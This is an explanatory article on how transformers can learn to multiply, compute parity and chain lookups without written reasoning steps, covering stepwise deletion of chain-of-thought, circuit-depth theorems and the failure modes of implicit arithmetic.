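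Transformers can therefore learn to multiply without chains of thought. Direct training stalls when every example is hard and the loss depends only on the final digits.

### A problem with no partial credit

Multiplication is too complicated to analyze in a proof, so theorists study parity. The answer is 1 if *k* secret positions in a string of *n* bits hold an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the string 101101 with secret positions 1, 3 and 4, all three bits are 1, so the answer is 1. The learner sees many strings with their answers but isn't told which positions count.

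A tiny network can represent the solution, which adds up the secret bits and checks whether the sum is odd, but finding the secret positions is hard. Suppose there are 16 and the learner has identified 15. The parity of those 15 bits matches the true answer exactly half the time, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With *n* = 30 there are 145,422,675 possible sets of 16 positions, and a nearly correct set predicts the answer no better than any other wrong set.

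For gradient descent this means that the gradient barely depends on the secret. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set *S* is the product $p_S(b) = \prod_{j\in S} b_j$. Let $g(b)$ be the derivative of the model's output with respect to one weight. With a squared-error loss, the secret enters the average gradient only through the correlation $\mathbb{E}[p_S(b)\,g(b)]$. The parities of different sets are uncorrelated with each other, and so

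$$\sum_{S} \big(\mathbb{E}[p_S(b)\, g(b)]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(b)^2].$$

Each of the 145 million candidate sets has a part of the gradient that could reveal it. The squares of these parts add up to at most the square of the typical size of *g*, so the part for a typical set is at most about 1/12,000 of that size. If *k* grows in proportion to *n*, this fraction shrinks exponentially and soon becomes smaller than the noise of a finite sample.

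Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a precise version, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues restate. When each gradient may contain a small error, any iterative method that uses a polynomial number of examples and gradient measurements ends with an average squared error close to 1. A model that always outputs 0 does just as well, since the answers are +1 or −1.

The result applies to learning parity with gradients, but not with every method. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination recovers the secret positions from slightly more than *n* examples. With noisy labels, no efficient method is known.

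Written steps remove the difficulty. Let $i_1, \dots, i_k$ be the secret positions and let the chain list the running parities

$$z_t = x_{i_1} \oplus x_{i_2} \oplus \dots \oplus x_{i_t},$$

where ⊕ adds modulo 2. The first step copies one input bit, and every later step combines the previous value with one new bit. At each step the learner has to choose among at most *n* positions instead of millions of sets. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer trained with such steps learns parity efficiently. But their model still writes out the whole chain whenever it answers.

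### Adding one secret bit at a time

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a one-layer network can go on to absorb this chain. Its output at position *i* of a sequence *a* is

$$f_W(a)_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\le i} W_{ij}\, a_j\Big).$$

Training changes only the matrix *W*. The function σ is a fixed zigzag that equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. At the last question bit, the perfect solution has a weight of 1 on each secret position and 0 on the others, so the sum is the number of ones in the secret positions, and σ turns that number into its parity.

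Training has *k* phases. In the first phase, the whole chain follows the question, so the network must output $z_1$ at the last question bit. In each later phase *t*, the chain starts at $z_t$, so the network must output $z_t$ at that position instead. When the phase begins, the weights there already pick out the first *t* − 1 secret positions, so the network still outputs $z_{t-1}$. This differs from $z_t$ exactly when the *t*-th secret bit is 1. That bit is therefore 1 in every example the network gets wrong, while an irrelevant bit is 1 in only about half of them, so the gradient can easily pick out the missing position.

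The same reasoning shows why deleting steps too fast fails. If the schedule dropped two steps at once, the model would make errors when exactly one of the two missing bits was 1. Each missing bit would then be 1 in half of the errors, just like an irrelevant bit, so the first gradient would not show which positions to add. Dropping the whole chain after the first phase would leave *k* − 1 positions to find together, which is nearly the original problem. Deng, Choi and Shieber found that faster deletion also made training on multiplication fail. The cause may be similar, although a token in the multiplication steps holds more than one bit.

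By the theorem, for a question of *d* bits, each phase needs a fresh batch of roughly $d^3$ examples (times a logarithmic factor) and a number of updates proportional to *d*. With high probability, the network writes every step correctly after phase 1 and gives the correct parity immediately for all $2^d$ inputs after phase *k*, which is internalization in the strict sense.

### Adding one level at a time

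Huang and colleagues use a chain that combines the secret bits pair by pair, and they hide it one level at a time during training. For *k* = 16, the levels hold 8, 4, 2 and 1 values. Training starts with every level visible, then hides the level with 8 values, then also the level with 4, then also the level with 2. A chain of *k* − 1 values takes $\log_2 k$ stages, here four, and the network has one layer per level.

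Halving works here because every target in a new stage is one pairing away from values the network can already compute. When blanks replace the first 8 values, the first layer reproduces them in its hidden states, and the second layer learns to pair them. The number of dependent steps the network must add at once matters more than the number of tokens deleted.

In the proof, a single update can find the correct pair of positions. Each layer applies a fixed function φ to its attention average, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1. The average of two bits, each +1 or −1, is 0 if they differ and ±1 if they agree, so φ of the average is their product. Before training, attention spreads evenly over all $n_t$ positions that stage *t* allows, and the average *z* is close to 0. There φ(*z*) is approximately $-1 + cz^2$ for some constant *c*. The squared term contains the product of every pair of bits, and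 only the correct pair's product correlates with the target. The loss gradient therefore has size about $2c/n_t^2$ at the two correct positions and is much smaller everywhere else. Huang and colleagues set the learning rate to $K n_t^2/(2c)$, where *K* is a whole number that grows slowly with *n*. One update then raises the two correct weights to *K*, and rounding to the nearest whole number returns the rest to zero. The softmax then puts nearly half the attention on each of the two positions.

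The signal is small, so the batch has to be large enough to detect it. Slightly more than $n^2$ examples per stage are enough to make the final error exponentially small. With direct training, the error stays near that of a constant guess for any polynomial number of examples.

Their 4-layer test network (*n* = 30, *k* = 16) trained with AdamW for 500 updates per stage instead of the single update in the proof, with 500 strings per update. Its perfect score therefore supports the staged removal of steps more than the algorithm in the theorem.

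### What the proofs assume

Both proofs train only the attention weights, which depend on positions and not on tokens. The feed-forward block is fixed and already does the arithmetic: the zigzag σ converts a count into a parity, and φ multiplies two signs. Training only has to determine which positions to read. A transformer that learns multiplication has to learn its feed-forward blocks as well. Tsilivis and colleagues think this explains why their theorem guarantees the right answer on every input while their trained transformers did worse on unfamiliar sequences, since the feed-forward blocks in those transformers had to change as steps disappeared.

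Both groups also round the weights to whole numbers. Tsilivis and colleagues do this at the end of each phase as a technical convenience, and their experiments succeed without it. Huang and colleagues depend on it more. Once a layer has learned its pairs, its later gradients are tiny, and rounding cancels them completely, so the layer stays frozen while the next one trains.

Their network also depends on the gates and the mask that limit where each layer can write and what each position can read. Without the gates, attention spread evenly over random bits gives an average near 0 at almost every position, and φ turns all these averages into −1, so the later layers receive nearly identical vectors. Tsilivis and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single layer whose attention has no softmax.

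The theorems show that removing steps can turn an infeasible search into a feasible one. They don't establish that an ordinary transformer, with trainable feed-forward blocks and no prescribed gates, will internalize its chain of thought, or that the method works beyond parity. The halving schedule also requires a known tree of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model would need some rule for dividing its reasoning into stages, and ordinary reasoning rarely has such a clear structure.

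### A mixture in place of a schedule

The order in which steps are removed may matter less than training on every stage of removal. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on parity with 25 input bits, 12 of them secret, and 10% of the labels flipped. They trained a two-layer feed-forward network, not a transformer, and gave it 11 partial parities as extra inputs. When they blanked out these hints one after another during training, the network learned to solve the task without them. It did equally well when each training example came from a randomly chosen stage, but training failed when all the hints were blank from the start.

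They also trained transformers on counters with a mixture of chain lengths, from no written states to all *T* of them. Every length was equally common, and a marker in each example gave the length of the answer. A single model learned to answer immediately or write out the full chain, depending on the marker. When it wrote the full chain, it also performed better on unfamiliar sequences than the model trained by gradual deletion. Training on a mixture requires no schedule tuning, and the mixture resembles natural text, in which explanations vary in length.

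Tsilivis and colleagues interpret these results as a positive distribution shift, a term from Medvedev and colleagues (2026). Training on data that differ from the test questions usually hurts performance. The shift is positive when the altered data are easier to learn from and success on them guarantees success on the original task. The mixture of chain lengths meets the second condition because direct questions make up 1/(*T* + 1) of the examples, so a model with error ε on the mixture has an error of at most (*T* + 1)ε on direct questions. With *T* = 25, an error of 0.1% on the mixture allows at most 2.6% on direct questions.

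The strict definition covers only a single training distribution that changes the inputs but keeps the correct output for each input the same. Training with written steps doesn't fit because it also changes what the model must output. Mixing easy and hard multiplication problems, as Qiu and colleagues did, fits better because it changes only the choice of questions. Both approaches put the intermediate results into the training data, either as written steps or as separate questions.

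A mixture can still fail if it contains too few worked examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes GPT-2 networks trained from scratch on 808,000 multiplication problems, some with a full chain of steps and the rest with the answer alone. On 7×7 products with chains in 10% of the examples, the networks failed to learn even the full-chain format after 38 GPU hours with all three random seeds. Unlike Tsilivis and colleagues' mixture, this one also had no partly shortened chains between the full working and the bare answer.

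## How can a fixed number of layers replace hundreds of written steps?

Gradually deleting the written steps during training can work only if some set of weights solves the task without them, and it isn't obvious that such weights exist. When GPT-2 Small multiplies two nine-digit numbers by writing out its working, it runs all 12 of its layers for each of 246 tokens, or 2,952 layers in sequence, before it begins the answer. Once trained with stepwise internalization, it begins the answer after 12 layers. Its accuracy on this task fell by only one percentage point, even though theorists have proved that written steps let transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

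A fixed number of layers can replace a long written chain when the problem has a small serial depth, meaning the length of the longest run of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Multiplication has a very small serial depth. The 246 tokens reflect how much there is to write down, but most of that work could happen at the same time. For problems with a large serial depth, the theorems predict that internalization will fail.

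### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists study a forward pass by translating it into a circuit, a network of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, or the number of operations that must happen one after another. Its size is the number of gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the central result, which *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, then TC⁰ circuits can compute anything it computes in one forward pass. TC⁰ circuits have a depth that stays constant as *n* grows and a size that grows no faster than some power of *n*. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each gate may read any number of inputs.

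A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. With extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, it can test whether at least *t* of the real inputs are 1. A row of such gates, one for every *t*, counts the ones in a long string in a single step. Attention can do something similar, because a head averages over any number of positions in one layer. A longer text makes the circuit wider but doesn't add depth.

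The precision matters because a number with about log *n* bits can hold a count up to *n*. If precision stays constant, the relevant class shrinks to AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Circuits in AC⁰ can't decide whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

Each written token adds depth because the next pass builds on the last one's output. He et al. prove that any constant number of passes stays within TC⁰, so a chain of ten or a hundred tokens doesn't lift the bound if its length is the same for every problem. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) and Li, Liu et al. (2024) showed that when the number of written tokens can grow polynomially with the problem's size, a transformer can solve problems that no single pass can, assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

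The theorems therefore rule out internalization only for problems outside TC⁰. Multiplication lies inside it.

### Long multiplication in four stages

Many of the steps in multiplying two nine-digit numbers can be done at once. The first stage is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. This gives 81 products from the times table, which can all be computed at the same time because none depends on another.

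The next step is to add up each column. A column holds at most nine products of at most 81 each, so its sum is at most 729, and threshold gates can compute it in a fixed number of steps. The units digits of these sums form one row, the tens digits form a second row shifted one column left, and the hundreds digits form a third row shifted two columns left. This leaves three numbers to add instead of 81 products.

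The third stage repeats this. Each column now holds three digits, which add up to at most 27, so the tally leaves only two rows.

The last stage adds two ordinary numbers. On paper, we work out carries one column at a time, from right to left. But a carry reaches a column exactly when some lower column adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A separate gate can check this for each possible starting column, and all the gates can run in parallel.

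For 8331 × 5015 the work is even shorter, because no column sum reaches 100:

| Column | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the column's products | 0 | 40 | 15 | 23 | 48 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Units digits | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens digits, moved up one column | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The written chain for this product takes 46 tokens. Here, a multiplication, a tally and one addition without carries give 41,779,965.

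The number of stages hardly depends on the length of the numbers. If each number has a billion digits, a column sum has at most 11 digits, so the first tally leaves 11 rows. Those add up to at most 99 per column, so the second tally leaves two rows, as before. With a refinement of the argument, the depth stays constant for numbers of any length.

The written chain is long because it follows the pencil-and-paper order, adds the rows one at a time and records one digit per token. Its nine partial products don't depend on each other.

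This argument shows that a shallow circuit exists, but not that GPT-2 Small can imitate it. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem converts transformers into circuits, and converting a circuit into a transformer may take more layers or width than a given model has. Here, the trained model's accuracy shows that GPT-2 Small is large enough, and a rough count makes this plausible. At each of the nine tokens of the second number, nine of a layer's 12 attention heads could each fetch one digit of the first number, so a single layer could cover all 81 digit pairs.

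The model also runs a new pass for each digit of the answer, and the number of digits grows with the problem. The limit on what a constant number of passes can compute therefore applies to each digit separately rather than to the whole product. The model gets much less of this benefit on word problems, because their answers are only about two tokens long.

### Combining values in pairs

Many calculations that don't reduce to counting still allow a weaker shortcut. If an operation gives the same result however the values are grouped, a network can repeatedly combine them in pairs, as in the parity tree of Huang and colleagues. With one round per layer, *k* values need $\log_2 k$ layers, so 16 values need four layers instead of 15 sequential steps.

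The tree takes fewer rounds but needs more space, since with 16 values the network must hold all eight first-round results at once. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Merrill and Sabharwal, who show that blank padding tokens increase what a transformer can compute by providing parallel scratch space. For parity, even the tree is deeper than necessary, because the one-layer network in Tsilivis and colleagues' proof counts all the ones among the secret bits in a single round.

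A semiautomaton looks much more serial. It is a machine with a finite set of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. For example, a lamp can be off, low or high. Button A moves it up one setting, or from high back to off, and button B turns it off. Finding the setting after four presses seems to require knowing the setting after three.

A network can get around this by working with whole tables instead of single settings. Button A's table sends off to low, low to high and high to off, while B's sends every setting to off. Two tables can combine into one, so the table for "A then B" sends every setting to off, and the table for "A then A" sends off to high, low to off and high to low. For the sequence A, B, A, A, the network can compute these two tables at the same time and then combine them into one that sends every setting to high, without working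 out the setting after the third press.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) proved that every semiautomaton has a shortcut of this kind. As Tsilivis and colleagues summarise it, a transformer can simulate *T* steps with a number of layers proportional to log *T*, and the width of its feed-forward blocks need only grow with the square of the number of states. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that training will find them. Training might instead find a slower solution with one layer per step, or no solution.

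### Four layers for 25 steps

Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with 4-layer transformers, mostly on counters that wrap around at some number *n*. The chains had 15 to 25 steps, too many for each step to have its own layer, yet left deletion still succeeded in many runs. It also worked for a machine that rearranges three objects, where the order of the inputs matters.

Some single-layer networks also succeeded, but they had to be very wide. The network for the counter that wraps at 3 had a feed-forward block of 8,192 units, four times as many as in the main experiments. Tsilivis and colleagues trained it by thinning the chain evenly.

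These networks are shallower than the tree. Tsilivis and colleagues' own version of the tree construction needs $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil$ layers, which is five for 25 steps. Counters allow a still shallower method, in which attention adds up all the inputs in one layer and the feed-forward block then takes the remainder. With 25 inputs between 0 and 6, the sum can be as high as 150, so a counter that wraps at 7 can wrap as many as 21 times. The feed-forward block would have to learn a sawtooth with that many teeth, which requires a wider block but no extra layers.

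In line with this, width helped more than depth. On the counter that wraps at 7, with 25 steps, Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with the same total number of weights. At about 20 million weights these were:

| Layers | Size of the hidden state | Width of the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 344 | 512 |

The shallow, wide networks internalized the chain most often. The 25-layer networks, which had a layer for every step, were poorly suited to the task. The same pattern held at smaller sizes and for counters that wrap at 11 and 13. In separate runs on parity, splitting the same hidden state among more attention heads also raised the success rate.

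Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the steps spread across the width of the model instead of through its layers. The comparison supports this for counters, but narrow, deep networks may simply have trained worse within the 50,000 updates, even if they could represent an equally good solution. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every model. In the Mistral model that Yu examined, the intermediate values of a chain of sums appeared in successively higher layers, even though a parallel sum would also have solved those problems.

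### Why some counters resist

Tsilivis and colleagues found that counters were harder to internalize when they wrapped at a prime number. They tried every number from 3 to 17, and counters that wrapped at 11 and 13 failed more often than those that wrapped at 14, 15 and 16. Widening the feed-forward blocks from 256 to 2,048 units generally raised success rates but helped the prime counters less.

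One partial explanation uses the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainder on division by 12 depends only on its remainders on division by 4 and by 3. So 7 becomes the pair (3, 1) and 10 becomes (2, 1). Adding the pairs gives (5, 2), and taking remainders again gives (1, 2). The only remainder on division by 12 with that pair is 5, which is also the remainder of 7 + 10 = 17. A network can therefore replace one large counter with two small ones that run in parallel.

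Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate the counter with about log *T* layers and a feed-forward width of

$$4\sum_{j=1}^{m} N_j + 2m + 4,$$

where $N_1, \dots, N_m$ are the prime powers that multiply to *n*. A prime can't be split, so its counter needs the full width:

| Counter wraps at | Prime powers | Their sum | Width in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 50 |
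| 12 | 4, 3 | 7 | 36 |
| 13 | 13 | 13 | 58 |
| 14 | 2, 7 | 9 | 44 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 70 |

Counters that wrap at 14 and 15 fit the pattern, but the one that wraps at 16 doesn't. Because 16 is a prime power, the theorem gives it the largest width in the table, yet networks internalized it more easily than 11 or 13. Insufficient width can't be the direct cause of the difficulty, because even the narrower networks had 256 units. Tsilivis and colleagues present the link between width and difficulty as a conjecture and suggest that a counter with a smaller representation takes fewer examples to learn.

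Partial credit may explain the result for 16. A counter that wraps at 16 contains smaller ones that wrap at 2, 4 and 8, so a network that has worked out only whether the total is odd can already rule out half of the answers. This lowers its loss and gives it something to build on. Counting modulo 11 has no such intermediate step because 11 is prime. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would cover all the composite numbers, and it resembles the reason direct training on multiplication stalls at the middle digits.

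### Rearranging five objects

A network can track a sequence of rearrangements of three objects in two rounds of counting, however long the sequence is. Each rearrangement is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, sometimes combined with a flip. A flip reverses the direction of the rotations that come after it. At every position, the network can first count the flips so far, and then add up the rotations so far, with a minus sign wherever the flip count was odd.

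Rearrangements of five objects have no such breakdown. Composing them in a tree still takes only logarithmic depth, but no one knows how to do it in constant depth. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts Barrington's 1989 proof that composing a string of rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC¹, meaning that a simple translation turns every problem in the class into one of composing such a string. If constant-depth threshold circuits could compose these strings, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the classes TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same.

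Most theorists believe the classes differ. If they do, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on this problem once the strings are long enough, regardless of how it is trained. Stepwise deletion could then internalize the chain only up to some length.

As far as the published record shows, the belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ was still unproved at the end of 2026, despite very rapid progress in complexity theory that year. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science as of October 7. One of them shows that randomness doesn't let algorithms do more in logarithmic memory, but no title concerns TC⁰ and NC¹. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post of November 25, describes AI proofs that VP and VNP differ (an algebraic relative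 of P versus NP) and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, but it doesn't mention a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

He and colleagues use a version of this problem to measure how much a transformer loses without its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit reaches on it, and they test on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. If the conjecture holds, the ceiling there is no better than guessing, about 1.7%.

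The transformers that He and colleagues trained had 4 layers and read strings of 8 to 128 elements. Networks that wrote the running product after each element solved every length, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that chain. Networks trained to answer directly did well on short strings but failed on long ones, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. None of the networks trained to write a chain with fewer steps than the string has elements solved the task.

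A 4-layer tree could combine 16 elements, so the theory suggests a collapse somewhere below 128. But these direct networks were trained without the steps, so they show what one pass learns under ordinary training. For parity and multiplication, that was far less than one pass can learn when the steps are removed gradually. The theorem also covers stepwise deletion, but only for strings that are long enough.

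### Looking up one fact after another

Much everyday reasoning consists of chained lookups rather than arithmetic. To name the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, a model must find the instructor first. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these lookups, or hops, a model can do in one pass in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They invented 500 people and linked them by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". They then trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on all the facts, written as sentences, and on questions that chained two, three or four of them. The questions came with answers but no intermediate names.

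The model learned all three kinds of question. It needed far more examples for each extra hop:

| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed for 80% accuracy | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues call the growth in required training data exponential. They tried only a few training sizes, so the thresholds are coarse, and three values of *k* can't distinguish an exponential curve from other steep ones. In a smaller world with 10 relations, each additional hop multiplied the required data by 4 or 5 instead of 10. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. The number of facts to combine was unchanged, so the increase comes from the number of possible combinations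 of relations.

The trained four-hop model computed the hops in order through its layers. Probes could decode all the intermediate people at the last token of the question and almost nowhere else. Yao and colleagues then replaced the hidden state at that token with one from a question that differed at a single hop. Swapping the first person had its strongest effect in the first layer, swapping the second mattered mainly in the second and third, and the effects of later hops appeared in higher layers. Tsilivis and colleagues did not find this ordering in their counters.

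It also suggests why hops are resource-intensive. The model stores facts in its weights, and storing a fact in one layer doesn't make it available in the next. A relation that the model looks up in layer 1 for one question may be needed in layer 3 for another.

Yao and colleagues back the finding with a lower bound on the number of layers *L*. For a model with *d* numbers per hidden state, *p* bits per number and *H* attention heads in each layer,

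$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

for some choice of relations. The proof exploits the word order of the question. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so the model processes them without knowing whom the question is about. The last few tokens can learn about the relations only through attention, and attention carries a limited number of bits per layer. Those bits must be enough to tell apart all the different maps that *k* relations can produce.

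The bound holds when the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person, which Yao and colleagues consider reasonable, and when *k* is at most two less than the number of people. The second condition explains how the number of layers can grow linearly here when a semiautomaton needs only logarithmically many. The semiautomaton theorem keeps the number of states fixed as the chain gets longer, but here the number of people has to grow with the number of hops. The tables that a tree would combine therefore grow too, until they no longer fit in a hidden state of fixed size.

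Training on two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop cut the number of four-hop examples the model needed from 2 million to 100,000, not counting the easier questions. Mixing all the questions together helped only slightly. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of chain lengths worked as well as an ordered schedule, but their mixture spelled out intermediate states in the text, while Yao and colleagues' easier questions did not. The comparison did not include deleting written hops one at a time, so a model that can already write out a lookup chain may need less data to internalize it.

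### One model at one length

All the limits on depth concern what happens as problems grow longer. In He and colleagues' definition, a task is maximally serial if, for every circuit depth and size, there is a length beyond which the circuit does no better than guessing. That length may depend on the depth and size, and the definition doesn't specify it. For any single length, a large enough network could store every answer in a table.

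The problem of combining rearrangements of five objects shows how far away such a limit can be. With a tree that uses one round per layer, 12 layers can combine 4,096 rearrangements, and 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, can combine $2^{96}$. If training found this tree, the model could solve the problem at any length people use, even though in theory a fixed number of layers can't solve it at every length.

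Yao and colleagues' bound is similarly loose for a real model. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per hidden state and 12 heads. At 16 bits per number, the inequality requires a second layer only for questions with more than 1.18 million hops, but with 500 people it covers at most 498 hops. The trained model spread four hops over several layers for reasons the inequality doesn't capture, such as how the model stored its facts.

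Even if a task is in TC⁰, a particular transformer may also not be able to learn it without written steps. The circuit's constant depth could exceed the model's, its size could be a high power of the input length *n*, and gradient descent could still fail to find the solution, as it does when GPT-2 Small trains on five-digit multiplication without steps.

The bounds also differ in which inputs they cover. Li, Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no shallow circuit solves it on every input. But a shallow circuit may still solve such a problem on all but a vanishing share of inputs, as He and colleagues point out. A model without a chain could then score close to 100% on a randomly drawn test set, the kind experimenters use to measure internalization.

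For most tasks of practical interest, no one knows the highest accuracy a model can reach in one pass, without written steps. In experiments by He and colleagues, erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. These models had been trained to rely on their chains, so the remaining accuracy is only a lower limit on what one pass could achieve. A model whose steps were removed gradually during training might do better, but the theorems don't establish by how much.

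## Where does implicit arithmetic break down?

GPT-2 Small can learn to multiply nine-digit numbers but fails at eleven digits. The theorems don't explain this failure, because multiplication has so little serial depth. Other failures are unrelated to the length of the numbers. One training run can collapse while an almost identical run succeeds, and a model that is nearly perfect on problems like its training data can make errors on problems from a different distribution. Some models that answer directly also learn a shortcut instead of the calculation.

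### Eleven-digit numbers

Deng, Choi and Shieber could not get GPT-2 Small to internalize its whole chain of thought for multiplying two 11-digit numbers. With every step removed, its accuracy was 0. Versions saved earlier in training did better, and one got more than 70% of the products right while running four times as fast as a model that writes out every step.

The chain lengths for 4, 5, 7 and 9 digits fit the formula $3K^2 + K - 6$, which gives 368 tokens for 11 digits, or 391 with the 23-token answer. If running time depends mainly on the number of tokens written, the faster model wrote only about 98 tokens and so internalized about 290 tokens of working. That is more than the entire 246-token chain of a 9×9 problem, though the model lost some accuracy. The 70% figure is also favourable, because Deng, Choi and Shieber plotted only the versions that no other version beat on both speed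 and accuracy.

They attribute the failure on 11×11 multiplication to the model's limited capacity. That is plausible, since even 4×4 multiplication needed two layers of four heads in Bai and colleagues' experiments. But the time limit may also have contributed. Every run stopped within 24 hours, and deleting 368 tokens at 8 tokens per epoch takes 46 epochs, or about 1.16 million updates, so the hardware had to make more than 13 updates per second to finish. A tree-shaped chain that worked on 9×9 also failed on 11×11.

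The same researchers have since gone beyond 11 digits. Their public demo on Hugging Face runs a GPT-2 model, trained by stepwise internalization, that multiplies two numbers of up to 20 digits each. Visitors can compare its answer digit by digit with the true product and with the answer of a GPT-2 model that writes its steps first, using up to 1,070 tokens. The demo gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how often the internalized model is right.

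The demo was also trained on numbers of mixed lengths, whereas each model in the paper was trained on a single length, according to *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the notes that accompany the code on GitHub. This may explain much of the difference in scale. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues had already reached 14 digits with mixed lengths and no written steps, so it is hard to know how much gradual deletion contributed to the demo's results.

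### Runs that differ only in their seed

Two 9×9 runs differed only in their random seed, but only one solved the task once all the steps were removed. Deng, Choi and Shieber present this as what can happen when tokens are removed too fast, but both runs removed 8 tokens per epoch, the researchers' usual rate for multiplication. The training setup that produced the 99% score can therefore also produce a model that fails. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, because one success in two is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 99%.

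Tsilivis and colleagues got a better estimate for their counters by training 30 networks with different seeds for each combination of task and chain length. With gradual deletion, almost every network either solved new problems reliably or did no better than guessing. An average would have hidden this split, so they report the share of runs with more than 95% accuracy.

Left deletion succeeded about a third of the time on three of the counters, so a researcher needs about three attempts on average to get one working model. This multiplies the amount of training, which already grows with the length of the chain.

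Deng, Choi and Shieber suggest detecting bad runs early and restarting them. However, a collapse in accuracy doesn't reliably identify a bad run. Their successful 7×7 run recovered from a drop to zero, so a rule that restarted training at the first collapse would have discarded it.

Even recent work sometimes doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained models to look many steps ahead in a proof and also tested them on outside benchmarks, but each of those benchmark results comes from a single training seed. Their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test questions, so a second training run could give a result outside them.

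### Sequences unlike the training data

Deng, Choi and Shieber trained each multiplication model only on numbers with exactly *K* digits and tested it on numbers of the same length. The 9×9 model's 99% accuracy on unseen nine-digit numbers therefore doesn't show whether it can multiply shorter ones.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained each counter that wraps at *n* on inputs that were equally likely to be any integer from 0 to *n* − 1. For the out-of-distribution test, they drew the inputs from a binomial distribution that favours large numbers. For a counter that wraps at 7, this raises the average input from 3 to 4.8 and the average total over 25 steps from 75 to 120.

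Totals of 120 or more are very rare in training. The total of 25 inputs drawn uniformly has a standard deviation of 10, so 120 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. In the last stage of training, when the network answers with no written states, it trains on 256,000 sequences (2,000 batches of 128), and only about one of them would have a total that high.

The shift makes little difference to a network that writes out every state. At each step it adds one input to the current state, and a counter that wraps at 7 has only 49 state-input pairs, all common in training. Across tasks and chain lengths, these networks' success rate fell slightly or not at all on the new sequences, while internalized networks were much less likely to stay above 95%.

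Tsilivis and colleagues followed individual runs on counters that wrap at 3 and 4, and accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell gradually as training removed more of the chain. The same networks had handled these sequences well while they still wrote out their states, so the weakness develops during internalization.

The suspected cause is the feed-forward block, which has to combine more inputs at once as intermediate states are removed. Training on uniformly sampled sequences may not be enough to teach it a robust rule. A network that adds all 25 inputs before taking the remainder has to handle every total up to 150, but nearly all its training totals lie between 45 and 105.

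Because of this decline, Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that their transformers did not internalize the chain in the strict sense.

### A shortcut that fails on subtraction

The unfamiliar sequences differ from the training data in their totals. A network can also fail on ordinary problems from its own training distribution if it has learned a method that fits only some of them. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues show this with short chains of equations such as

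$$a = 6 + 2, \qquad b = a - 3, \qquad c = 4 + b,$$

where the model must give the value of the last variable. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so answers run from 0 to 22. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on questions and answers with no CoT, using problems of one to five steps. To prevent the model from reusing memorized results, they removed test problems whose opening calculations, beyond the first step, also appeared in training.

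When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model got 100% of the new problems right. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on either length.

Lin and colleagues then looked for the intermediate values inside this model. They replaced small blocks of hidden states with those from a problem in which one number was different, and measured the effect on the score for the right answer. The blocks that affected the score were at the end of each equation, in higher layers for later equations. Next they changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the second result the same. For example, *a* = 4 + 6 and *d* = *a* + 5 became *a* = 4 + 1 and *d* = *a* + 10, which both give *d* = 15. The effect faded from the third equation on, as it should if the later steps use only the value of *d*.

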